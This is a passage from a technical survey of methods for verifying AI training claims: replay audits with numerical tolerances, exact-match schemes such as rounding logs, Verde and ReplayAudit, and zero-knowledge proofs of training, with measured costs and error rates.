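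A match also does not show where the data came from. If a developer used an undeclared model to write some of the training text, the replay would use the same text and still match. Nor does a match rule out undeclared runs, including trial runs the developer discarded before the one it declared. The developer could also fine-tune the audited model and offer customers the new version. OPEN-1B's guarantee covers only pretraining, so any later training would need its own record. Customers would also need a way to check which weights a service uses.

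Hardware invariance makes all supported chips give the same bits, so a verifier can no longer use rounding to tell which GPUs a developer used. A verifier who needs to know what hardware a developer has, for instance to enforce a limit on computing power, would have to find out some other way.

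## Audit trials that accept small numerical differences

A verifier who can't get an exact match can replay part of the training and accept the record if the result is close enough. Several groups have tried this, mostly on small models. What they could detect depended heavily on the tolerance, which is the largest difference the verifier accepts as honest.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, described the scheme that most later work builds on. They devised it partly to settle ownership disputes, and it works as follows:

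1. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of the examples in each batch and hashes of those examples. It signs this record and publishes it in encrypted form with a date.
2. The verifier runs a statistical test to check that the starting weights look random. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
3. The verifier replays the stretches in which the weights moved furthest, because errors in a false record are easier to see there.
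4. The verifier accepts each stretch if the distance between the replayed and recorded weights is no greater than the tolerance.

The trainer has to keep extra records but doesn't have to change how it trains. The tolerance must be larger than the error of an honest replay but smaller than the distance between two models trained independently from scratch. Jia and colleagues measured this error and distance for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, over 78,000 training steps. When they replayed one step at a time, the error was about 0.001 of the distance between two independent models. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and batches, the error was 0.955 of that distance, so the repeat was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model.

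PyTorch's deterministic operations reduced the whole-run error to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They didn't reduce the error on a larger classifier. Srivastava and colleagues later got identical weights from repeated runs on the same type of GPU, so Jia and colleagues' deterministic setting probably left some source of randomness uncontrolled. Replaying training from checkpoints saved every 390 steps gave a smaller error than the deterministic repeat of the whole run.

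A replay error of 0.001 could be a large part of the change that one honest training step makes. If the 78,000 steps went in random directions, each would cover only a few thousandths of the distance between independent models.

The scheme also assumes that a cheat wants to use less computation than honest training requires. That fits a thief who claims someone else's model, but a developer hiding its training data might be willing to use more. Researchers have since used less computation than honest training requires to forge records that pass such checks, according to *SciCheck*. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists resistance to cheating and use on very large training runs as unsolved problems.

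### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets the harder goal of letting a verifier confirm which data produced a model, even if the developer can use more computing power than the original run did. The developer has to derive the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the data order, from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing one example changes both.

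Their main new test uses temporary overfitting. Just after a model trains on a text, it predicts that text better than similar texts it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. They measure it as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on text d

W stands for the weights at a checkpoint. If the record is true, M for a segment's texts should on average be highest at the checkpoint right after that segment. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which they trained for 18,000 steps on four NVIDIA A40 GPUs, and in published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models. It weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate was low, but was still visible in the largest model.

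The same effect helps show whether the developer skipped some of the declared data. The verifier ranks texts by how much the model's loss on them fell between two checkpoints, and finds the level below which 10 percent of the unseen texts lie. If the model trained on the declared texts, far fewer than 10 percent of them should be below that level. If 2 percent are, the developer can have skipped at most about 0.02 / 0.10 = 20 percent of the declared texts, because about 10 percent of any skipped texts should fall below the level, as with other unseen texts. In tests on GPT-2 with 20 random seeds, this method distinguished honest segments from ones with only 5 percent of the data missing.

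The overfitting test avoids the hardware problem almost entirely. The verifier takes the recorded weights as given and calculates all the losses on its own chips, so it doesn't have to reproduce the developer's rounding. Testing 1 percent of the texts takes only about 1.3 percent as much computation as the training run.

But it can't detect undeclared extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. To detect such data, Choi and colleagues replay suspicious segments. They measure the error as the distance between the original and replayed results, divided by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. They added either 50 percent more web text or 5 percent computer code to one segment of 1,000 steps. Both changes produced errors clearly larger than the differences between honest repeats.

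Smaller additions can escape detection, and Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet find copyright violations or backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the developer can't fix the data in advance.

### Replay errors in larger blocks

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model (train an existing model further) but aren't allowed to see its weights. The company trains on GPUs, divides the training into blocks of a few layers and a few steps each, and saves the numbers at the edges of each block. The customer picks blocks to check, and a protected area of an ordinary processor recomputes them and returns only the verdict.

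Jin and colleagues trained on NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and checked the results on Intel processors. Their four models included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. The replay error grew when a block covered more layers or more steps. Smaller blocks kept the error down but required more records, as these results for Llama-3.1-8B show:

| Block size | Extra training time | Storage for 2,048 examples | Time to check one block |
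|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 seconds |
| 4 layers, 8 steps | 21% | 146 GB | 48 seconds |
| 4 layers, 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 seconds |

When the finished models ran in BF16, the errors were too large for firm guarantees. In many setups, errors from honest replays were at least as large as a deliberate change that could alter the model's answer, so no tolerance could separate the two. FP32 made the errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least FP32 for checking a model's outputs, though this would slow down a service that normally runs in BF16.

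They consider BF16 good enough for checking training. The harmful weight changes they tested were orders of magnitude larger than the replay errors. They think false alarms are unlikely but don't report a measured rate.

That conclusion depends partly on how they measure error. They divide it by the size of the weights, whereas Choi and colleagues divide it by how far the weights moved. Suppose a block of training changes the weights by 0.1 percent and the replay ends 0.05 percent away from the record. The error is 0.0005 by the first measure and 0.5 by the second. If that training had never happened and the recorded weights were unchanged, the error would still be only 0.001 by the first measure. So the results are better evidence that the system can catch harmful changes to the weights than that it can confirm every step of fine-tuning.

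### Combining statistics with spot checks

*SciCheck* tests a two-stage audit, starting with a check of the whole run that takes less compute. For this check, the verifier trains its own reference model and uses it to build a statistical judge, a program that looks for unusual patterns in 15 or 16 measurements per step, such as the loss and the gradient size. The verifier then replays ten random 50-step segments. The tolerance is ten times the largest error the verifier saw when replaying its own honest run, with errors again measured relative to how far the weights moved.

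The main experiment included 1,620 training runs of three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The researchers carried out some runs honestly. In others, they altered the gradients, corrupted part of the training data, or skipped the last part of training and fabricated its record.

| Result of the combined check | Particle-physics classifier | Image classifier | Model that reconstructs digits |
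|---|---|---|---|
| Honest runs rejected | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Runs with altered gradients or corrupted data accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs missing the last 10% of training accepted | 38% | 47% | 31% |
| Runs missing the last 30% accepted | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Runs missing the last half accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the false acceptances in this table came from sampling, since ten random segments often miss a false stretch that covers only a tenth of the run. One came from the tolerance, which varied between 0.05 and 0.84 across verifiers because the image classifier's GPU operations don't repeat exactly. A record whose weights never changed has an error of 1 by this measure, so a tolerance of 0.84 excludes very little. A verifier with a tolerance of 0.65 passed a segment in which only 35 of the 50 steps were real, because the segment's error was 0.58.

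Halving the safety margin would have caught that segment. However, the spot check wrongly rejected about 3 percent of the honest image-classifier runs even with the full margin, and it would probably have rejected more with a smaller one.

The statistical judge added little, since it could hardly distinguish invented records from honest ones, and the spot check alone was as accurate as the combination or slightly more so. The judge also relies on statistics that the trainer reports, and it was slow. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mainly because of the reference run, while the spot check took less than 1.5 seconds. The researchers timed these steps on an NVIDIA H100 and don't report replays on a different type of chip, so their tolerances may be too tight for an auditor with other hardware.

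### Choosing a tolerance

Engineers who test kernels often use fixed limits on numerical differences. *KernelMutate* (2026) allows 0.0001 in FP32 and 0.01 in BF16, plus the same fraction of the number's size, and describes these limits as policies rather than error bounds. These limits would be far too loose for checking fine-tuning. A typical step may change a weight by only 0.00001, so a limit of 0.01 would accept a record in which the step never happened.

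A verifier can instead calculate a limit from the theory of rounding or measure how much honest results differ. Yao and colleagues compared these approaches for finished models running in FP32. They ran 50 inputs per model on four types of NVIDIA GPU, recorded the largest differences in each operation and tripled them for safety. They then searched for deliberate changes that would alter a model's answer without exceeding the limit. This table shows the highest success rate in any group of target answers:

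| How they set the limit | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rounding theory | 58.6% | 12.6% | 0% |
| Theory that treats rounding errors as random | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Measured differences, tripled | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measured limits caused no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, though a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3 percent would also fit that result. The limits apply to individual operations in a forward pass, so they can't be used directly to check the weights after several training steps.

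The reliability of a measured limit depends on the honest runs used to set it. *DiFR* (2025), a method for checking language-model outputs, tests statistically whether ordinary numerical noise could explain a difference. The reference runs can include every GPU type and parallelism layout that the verifier will accept.

The verifier should also test the limit on new data. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) describes a check on repeated language-model answers that seemed to separate honest answers from false ones perfectly, partly because the researchers chose the threshold using the same answers they tested it on. On new questions, the revised check wrongly rejected 1 of 45 honest pairs and wrongly accepted 1 of 105 false ones. Holding the exact prompt constant had reduced false rejections from 15.6 to 2.2 percent, so removing a known cause of variation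 can help honest developers without loosening the limit.

### What a tolerance lets through

A tolerance wide enough for honest hardware differences will also admit some false records. Suppose that honest replays on another GPU have an average error of 0.04, relative to the distance the weights moved, and a standard deviation of 0.01. An undeclared change to the data raises the average error to 0.07 with the same spread. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are independent, the verifier has these choices:

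| Tolerance | Honest segments rejected | False segments accepted | Chance that an honest developer fails at least one of 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16% | 2.3% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 2.3% | 16% | 37% |
| 0.07 | 0.13% | 50% | 2.7% |

Only the loosest of these tolerances is fair to an honest developer who faces 20 checks. It still works well against widespread cheating, because a developer who made the change in every segment would have about a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 20. But a developer who changed only one segment would pass half the time even when the verifier picked that segment. More checks also help much less against small changes. If a change raised the average error only to 0.05, a developer who made it in every segment would have a 63 percent chance of passing.

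Distance is a crude measure because it reduces billions of differences to one number. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints can lie within the same tolerance. Small differences can also add up across segments. If each of 100 segments has an error equal to 0.04 of one segment's movement, the total error is about 0.4 of one segment's movement when the errors point in unrelated directions, and 4 times one segment's movement when they all point the same way.

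A verifier could look for such a trend across many replays, but honest errors aren't always random. Chips that cut off extra bits can push results consistently in one direction. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a design for checking private training, therefore accounts separately for deviations within its tolerance and the larger ones its spot checks are meant to catch.

### When a close match is enough

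The main argument for tolerances is practical. *OVIG* (2026) says bitwise replay is hard to deploy in optimized training because the controls it requires can add overhead or change how the developer trains. With a tolerance, the developer can keep its usual kernels and the verifier can use another type of chip. *DTX* argues that tolerances can also be rigorous if engineers derive them from error bounds and still require exact equality wherever rounding has no effect.

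A close match can be enough to verify claims about large quantities. If a developer left out half of its training data or did only half of the declared steps, many segments would be false and the errors would probably be far outside the tolerance. The same applies if the developer declared only a tenth of the computation it used, since the recorded steps would have to account for far more change in the weights than they could produce. A close match is not enough to verify that the developer never used a particular book or never planted a backdoor, because the resulting errors could be small enough to fall within the tolerance.

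Short segments keep the tolerance small, but none of these trials used the narrow formats in which AMD and NVIDIA chips differ most. A tolerance for MXFP4 might have to be much wider even for a single step. Short segments also need frequent checkpoints, which take up a lot of storage. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead retrain a segment after the verifier has chosen it, saving checkpoints closer together, and repeat this until the segments are short enough for the verifier to replay.

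## Audit trials that require an exact match

An auditor who demands an exact match doesn't need a tolerance, but has to deal with rounding differences another way. Srivastava and colleagues have the auditor copy the trainer's rounding. *Verde* relies on everyone using the same reproducible arithmetic. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses the same type of chip for training and audit.

### Copying the trainer's rounding

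Rounding to a coarser format removes nearly all differences between chips, except where two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. The method of Srivastava and colleagues deals with those exceptions:

1. To produce a model in FP32, the trainer calculates each layer in FP64, which has 29 more mantissa bits. Differences between chips then start far beyond the digits that FP32 keeps.
2. After each layer, in both the forward and the backward pass, the trainer rounds the results to FP32.
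3. For every rounded number, the trainer writes "up", "down" or "ignore" in a log.
4. The auditor repeats the training on its own chip in the same way. If it would round a number down where the log says "up", or the reverse, it follows the log.
5. Both parties hash the weights at the same regular intervals and build a Merkle tree from the hashes.

The "ignore" entry prevents false corrections. Suppose neighbouring FP32 numbers are 1 apart. If the trainer gets 7.4999 and the auditor gets 7.5001, they round to 7 and 8. The trainer logged "down", so the auditor uses 7 instead. But if the trainer gets 6.9999 and the auditor gets 7.0001, both round to 7, the trainer by going up and the auditor by going down. Copying "up" would wrongly move the auditor to 8. The trainer therefore logs "ignore" when a value is too close to an FP32 number.

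Srivastava and colleagues set this cutoff for each type of layer by comparing pairs of GPUs. As a fraction of the gap between neighboring FP32 numbers, it ranged from 0.305 for convolutions, the main operation in image classifiers, to 0.499 for normalization layers, just below the rounding boundary of 0.5. *Verde* objects that the method is secure only if differences between chips always stay within the extra bits, which nobody can guarantee.

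The two parties also need the same random numbers. Srivastava and colleagues found that PyTorch's generator gave identical values on five types of GPU only when they requested no more than 40,960 at a time. When they requested 40,961, the oldest GPU gave different values from the same seed. They therefore generated random numbers in smaller batches.

### Results and log sizes

With these corrections, complete training runs of ResNet-50 and GPT-2 matched exactly for every pairing of the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. The table gives the figures for one training step.

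| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Trainer's time | 28 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Auditor's time | 31 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Log with one byte per number | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log after packing and compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Numbers the auditor had to correct | About 25 | About 21 |

With the method, the trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as without it, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. If the baseline run, which had no rounding or logging, also used FP64, these ratios exclude the slowdown from FP64 itself, which can be large on GPUs built mainly for narrower formats.

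The auditor used fewer than one in a million of the logged choices. The trainer has to log the rest because it can't predict which numbers another chip will round differently. Packing five three-way choices into one byte makes the log smaller, and they fit because they have only 243 possible combinations. When the researchers also rounded off the last five bits of the FP32 mantissa, neither model needed any corrections. This fits the theory, because each bit removed halves the chance that a rounding boundary falls between two chips' results. The coarser rounding hardly changed the test loss but made training slower. A longer run could still produce a rare exception, so the auditor couldn't safely do without the log.

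The logs would be much larger in a modern training run, because they grow with the number of tokens and the GPT-2 test used only 512 tokens per step. With the 4.7 million tokens in a typical OPEN-1B step, the same small model would need a log of about 184 GB per step, or roughly 15 petabytes over 400 billion tokens. Srivastava and colleagues point out that saving GPT-2's state at every step, as proof-of-learning would require for a low error, takes 2.78 GB per step, about 140 times as much as their log. But the log becomes larger than the saved state once a step has more than about 71,000 tokens.

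*Verde* also criticises the size of the logs, but attributes them to the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment used the version with 117 million, so the problem is worse than *Verde* suggests. *OVIG*, which accepts small differences in gradients, estimates that when fine-tuning one small part of a 4-billion-parameter model, rounding logs would need about 1,149 times as much storage and data transfer as OVIG, and 4.75 times the extra computation. Much of the gap arises because the log has to cover the whole model even when only a small part is changing, while OVIG keeps a checkpoint only every 2,000 steps. OVIG's developers made this estimate without running both methods at full scale.

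Srivastava and colleagues leave distributed training to future work. A cluster adds up gradients from many GPUs, so it would have to round and log those sums as well.

Because the auditor follows the trainer's log, a dishonest trainer has a little freedom in how it rounds numbers near a rounding boundary. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to build an arbitrary behaviour into the model, since the trainer still has to use the declared data and settings. They haven't worked out exactly what a trainer could achieve with this freedom. It would be greater in narrower formats. If two chips' FP32 results differed by one bit and the trainer rounded them to BF16, about 1,400 of GPT-2's 92 million logged numbers per step would need correcting. An auditor could count its corrections and investigate if there were far more than honest runs produce.

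### Finding the first disputed checkpoint

Once honest runs match exactly, the trainer and auditor can search their Merkle trees for the first checkpoint that differs. If each tree covers eight checkpoints and the trainer cheated between the fifth and the sixth, three comparisons below the root identify the sixth as the first that differs. A judge then reruns the training between those two checkpoints, and it too has to follow the rounding log unless it has the trainer's type of chip. The judge can penalise the trainer for false training or the auditor for a false accusation, so neither side has to trust the other. If the trainer refuses to reveal a hash within a set time, it fails the audit. Teutsch and Reitwießner designed this kind of search for blockchains in 2019.

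The auditor has to repeat the whole training run, after which finding the disputed checkpoint takes little extra work. A client can hire several auditors, and one honest auditor is enough to expose a false run.

### Verde's referee

Under *Verde*, a client gives the same training job to two or more providers. If their results match, the client accepts them. If not, a referee with little computing power, who may be the client, settles the dispute as follows:

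1. Each provider sends the hashes of a few evenly spaced checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
2. The providers rerun the stretch just before that checkpoint and save checkpoints closer together. They repeat this until the disagreement is down to a single training step.
3. Each provider sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
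4. The referee decides which provider got that operation wrong.

With 20 checkpoints per round, a dispute about a run as long as OPEN-1B's would take four rounds. Each provider would rerun about 4,260 of the 80,957 steps, or 5.3 percent. With 100 checkpoints per round, each would rerun about 1 percent, but storage for an 8-billion-parameter model would rise from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

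The referee can sometimes decide without doing any of the training arithmetic. If the providers ran different operations, the referee checks which one the client's model specifies. If they used different inputs, the referee traces the input back to an earlier result that both accepted. The referee has to recompute the operation only if the providers agree on the operation and its inputs but not on the output. Recomputing it takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

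If at least one provider is honest, the client receives that provider's result. If all of them are dishonest, the client may receive a false result, and if they agree on it in advance, the referee never gets involved. *Verde* therefore calls for a large pool of providers that are unlikely to collude or to share faults, as could happen if they used the same data centre.

The procedure fails if honest providers can get different results. If one used an A100 and the other an H100, both with ordinary software, their results would probably differ in one of the first matrix multiplications, long before any step where a provider might have cheated. The referee would recompute that multiplication and reject the provider whose chip rounded differently from its own. If the referee used a third type of chip, it might reject both. This is why *Verde* needs the RepOps library. The first version of RepOps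 worked only in FP32 and made training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take 67 percent longer on an A100 and 374 percent longer on an older T4.

Because at least two providers have to run the whole training job, this approach suits outsourced fine-tuning better than a frontier training run. An auditor who replayed only part of a large run could still use the same search to settle a dispute about that part.

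### ReplayAudit

Xia and colleagues designed ReplayAudit for clients who pay a provider to fine-tune a language model. The fine-tuning uses LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. For every step, the provider records hashes of the training state and the batch, along with the reported loss, the learning rate and the size of the weight update. Each record includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old record would invalidate all the later ones. The provider also saves a full checkpoint every five steps.

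After training, the provider seals the complete record. The auditor draws steps at random only after that, then loads the checkpoint before each one and replays the training up to that step. Every bit of the resulting state has to match the record.

In separate tests, Xia and colleagues replayed 900 fine-tuning steps of Qwen2.5-7B, 900 of Llama-3.1-8B and 300 of Qwen2.5-14B, and all 2,100 matched exactly. The trainer and auditor used the same type of GPU and the same software, as ReplayAudit requires, so the result shows only that fine-tuning can repeat exactly on matching equipment. When Xia and colleagues compared BF16 matrix products on a GPU and a CPU, between 0.04 and 0.2 percent of the values differed, so an auditor with different hardware would reject honest training.

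Deterministic kernels caused most of the slowdown. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the complete system added 13 percent to training time with texts of 512 tokens and 50 percent with texts of 2,048 tokens. Hashing and recording accounted for less than 1 percentage point of the increase. NVIDIA reports a slowdown of only 2 percent for its own deterministic mode, which suggests that better kernels could help.

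In a trial of the whole system, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and falsified three of them. The auditor selected ten steps at random, accepted the first seven it checked and rejected the eighth, where the provider had reported a weight update of zero but the replay gave 0.085. Separate checks also caught the other two false steps. The random audit stopped at the first false step but still took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Those 145 seconds included loading the model and replaying 34 steps, some of them repeats.

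ReplayAudit directs most of its checks to steps with unusual losses or weight updates. The benefit depends on the kind of cheating. In runs of 200 steps with five false ones, ten random checks have a 23 percent chance of picking at least one false step. When the researchers quadrupled the learning rate in the false steps, directing the checks raised that chance to 64 percent. When they skipped weight updates instead, the chance was 30 percent in one run and 5 percent in the other two. The provider supplies the numbers used to rank the steps, so it has some influence over which ones the auditor checks. An auditor who wants a guaranteed chance of detection should therefore calculate it from the random checks alone.

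### Replaying on the trainer's own machines

Liu and Sharma replay training steps on the trainer's own hardware, so they don't need a second set of chips. A checking program runs beside the training software and records a fingerprint of the weights at every step. To calculate the fingerprint, it multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the smaller result. It also replays randomly chosen steps and adds the results to a signed record that outsiders can check.

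Liu and Sharma tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, including runs that split a model among several GPUs. For the largest, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The verifier does little computation and doesn't need the details of the training method. Security depends on the trainer being unable to imitate or alter the checking program, which runs on a machine the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to make both difficult, but call the protection an engineering assumption. Their formal proof assumes a stronger cryptographic link that would be slower.

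### Trust, disclosure and faults

The schemes differ in how much the checker has to recompute and in what the developer has to reveal:

| Scheme | Who or what has to be trustworthy | What the checker sees | How much someone recomputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding logs, Srivastava and colleagues | At least one auditor | Data, settings, weights and rounding logs | The whole run, then one segment if there is a dispute |
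| *Verde* | At least one provider, and the referee | Providers and referee have the model's design, starting weights and data | The whole run at least twice, then about 1 to 5 percent more in a dispute |
| OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues | Enough independent auditors to cover the run | Everything, because it is public | Single steps, shared among many auditors |
| ReplayAudit, Xia and colleagues | The auditor and its random draw | The base model, plus checkpoints and batches for the chosen stretches | The chosen steps and those since the last checkpoint |
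| Checking program, Liu and Sharma | The program on the trainer's machine | A signed record and the starting state, plus the final weights | Random steps, on the trainer's machine |

A frontier developer would probably object to most of these disclosures. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme works for a closed model only if the trainer is willing to show the auditor the weights. ReplayAudit reveals fewer checkpoints and batches, but the auditor still needs the full base model to replay even one step. The auditor also sees the steps between the last checkpoint and the step it chose. A developer could reduce the risk of leaks by having the auditor work inside its own data centre, but the auditor would then have to trust the machines there.

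When silent data corruption causes a mismatch, the rounding-log scheme and *Verde* can locate the error, but neither has a separate verdict for accidents. A provider with a faulty chip therefore loses the dispute just as a dishonest one would. With *Verde*, the client still gets the right result if another provider was honest and had no such fault.

ReplayAudit returns "inconclusive" if the auditor's software fails during a check, but this helps only when the failure is noticeable. If the auditor's chip returns a wrong number without raising an error, the replay doesn't match and the provider gets the blame. Auditors should therefore repeat any mismatched step on a second machine before rejecting a record. If the second replay matches, the fault was probably in the first audit.

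## Cryptographic proofs and secure chips

A zero-knowledge proof of training would spare the developer most of the disclosures that replay requires. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a proof that a developer correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, where the proof reveals nothing else about either. The developer computes the proof, and the verifier can check it in seconds without the developer's type of chip.

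Cryptographic proofs appeal to rivals because neither side has to trust the other or give away anything valuable. A government could check a foreign company's claim without learning the company's methods, and the company couldn't cheat without breaking the cryptography.

Such a proof can also help auditors answer later questions about the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first proves that the committed data produced the committed weights. Auditors can then request other calculations on the committed data and weights, so a publisher could in principle find out whether the dataset contains a certain book. Like an exact replay, though, the proof doesn't rule out undeclared training runs.

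### Exact integers and rounded numbers

Most proof systems calculate in a finite field, the set of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime. Results that reach p wrap around to 0, like the hours on a clock. This arithmetic has no rounding, so a small random test can check a large calculation.

Freivalds' algorithm is a simple example. Suppose a developer claims that a matrix C is the product of A and B, and all three are 4,096 by 4,096. The verifier picks a random list of numbers, r, and checks whether

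A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. If any entry of C is wrong, the two sides agree with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for the commonly used prime 2³¹ − 1. Zero-knowledge systems often use a related test, sumcheck, and combine it with commitments so that the verifier doesn't have to see the matrices.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) points out that Freivalds' test rejects honest answers in floating-point arithmetic, because the two sides of the equation add numbers in different orders and so round differently. If the test accepts small differences, a cheat can exploit that allowance at every step of the proof.

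*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows how to limit that damage. The verifier always accepts an honest proof if the answer is very close to the exact result, and almost always rejects a proof if the answer is beyond a second, larger distance, but it guarantees nothing in between. The result is theoretical, and the precision required grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the calculation. The method also measures distance from the exact answer, not from what the chip returned. After many training steps, even honestly computed weights may be far from the exact answer, so the method would probably work best on short segments of training.

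A proof system can also imitate floating-point arithmetic with integers, but every operation then needs extra checks on the exponent and the rounding. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) compares the two approaches for one token passing through the seven weight matrices of one layer of Qwen2.5-14B. The integer proofs took 95 seconds. Floating-point proofs would have taken about 34 hours, an estimate scaled up from the time to prove eight columns of each matrix.

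Developers of proof systems usually convert the model to integers and prove the integer version, which can behave very differently from the original. To handle functions such as square roots, these systems look up the answer in a table. In one part of Qwen2.5-7B, the inputs to such a function ranged from 0 to about 65,000, so a table with 65,536 entries had steps of about 1, and two thirds of the inputs were treated as zero. With tables of this size throughout the model, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 1,500 times that of the original. Yoon and colleagues fixed this by using a larger table for that one function. Without the fix, a developer could have produced a valid proof about a model that barely worked.

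The mismatch is more serious for training, because the proof has to show how one particular set of weights was produced. If a developer trained a model in BF16 and then proved an integer version of the run, the weights from the two runs would diverge, much as they do between different chips. The proof would apply only to the integer model, which nobody uses.

Training in integers from the start would avoid this. Most of OPEN-1B's layers already multiply 8-bit integers, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that Freivalds' test works directly on such arithmetic. But they say no frontier model yet uses 8-bit integers for all its pretraining. The test might also work on the 4-bit sums that CertiSum certifies as exact.

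### What proofs of training have cost

The earliest proofs of training covered only simple models such as logistic regression. *zkDL* (2023) extended them to neural networks with millions of weights. A year later, Abbaszadeh and colleagues built Kaizen, which merges the proof of each step with the proof of all earlier steps. The verifier checks a single 1.36-megabyte proof in about a tenth of a second, however long the training runs.

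For language models, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, introduced a system that proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update of LoRA fine-tuning. The system is now called VeriLoRA. In October 2026, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, proposed proving the finished model's performance instead of the training steps. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them.

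| Source | What one proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One update of an 8-layer network with 10 million weights, on 64 examples | Under 1 second |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One update of VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, on 16 images | 22 minutes |
| Liao and colleagues | One fine-tuning step of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, on one text | 122 seconds, plus 156 for commitments |
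| Liao and colleagues | One fine-tuning step of OPT-13B, on one text | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments |
| Liang and colleagues | Loss of a finished 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens | 131 seconds for the main operations |

The first two times aren't directly comparable, because an image classifier like VGG-11 uses many of its weights repeatedly for each image, and Kaizen also has to merge its proofs.

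Even fine-tuning takes a lot of computation to prove. For OPT-13B, proving 1,000 steps with one text each would take about nine days on one A100, including the commitments. With 128 texts per step, it would take more than three years if the time grew in proportion to the number of texts. The verifier would need only about an hour to check the 1,000 proofs.

The method of Liang and colleagues takes the same time however long the model trained, but it can't show what data or how much compute the developer used. It could still support other audits, such as the overfitting test of Choi and colleagues, which needs only the losses of successive checkpoints on certain texts. A developer could prove those losses without handing over the weights. But the auditor would have to know the texts, and the losses would come from an integer copy of the model, which might blur small differences.

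### A design for frontier models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove the BF16 and FP32 operations that the GPUs actually carried out. They cite an earlier estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, and reduce this by proving only samples:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of one training step.
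2. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, while separate devices hash the traffic between machines.
3. Once this record is final, the auditor chooses steps and random entries within their results.
4. The developer reruns those steps from saved weights. It then proves that the chosen entries match the hashes and follow from their inputs.

The proof splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and mantissa, which are all integers, and checks that they obey the rules of rounding. The auditor learns roughly how large the model is and how many layers it has, but not the rest of the design.

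The rerun has to reproduce the hashed numbers bit for bit, so the developer must train deterministically. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested how much this slows training, but most of their other figures are estimates:

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from deterministic training, Llama 7B on eight H100s | 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096, 8.2% with 8,192 | Measured |
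| Bandwidth lost when GPUs that share a layer add their results deterministically | 64% or 89%, depending on the setting | Measured |
| Slowdown from hashing | 0.5 to 1.5% | Estimated (a test program caused 1.6 to 3.3%) |
| Equations to prove one multiplication and addition | About 90 | Estimated, with a range of 50 to 150 |
| Time to prove one full step of a 405-billion-parameter model | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Estimated |
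| Cost of all proofs for a $100 million run | $326,000 | Estimated |
| Time to build a deployable proof of concept | 36 months | Estimated |

The bandwidth loss arises in tensor parallelism, where several GPUs share each layer and combine partial sums. The fast method in NVIDIA's communication library stops being deterministic for messages above 128 megabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the effect on a whole run to be small, since GPUs can calculate while they communicate, but they haven't tested this. They propose writing a new routine that adds in a fixed order. Zhang and colleagues have already built kernels on that principle, but these took 22 to 63 percent more time.

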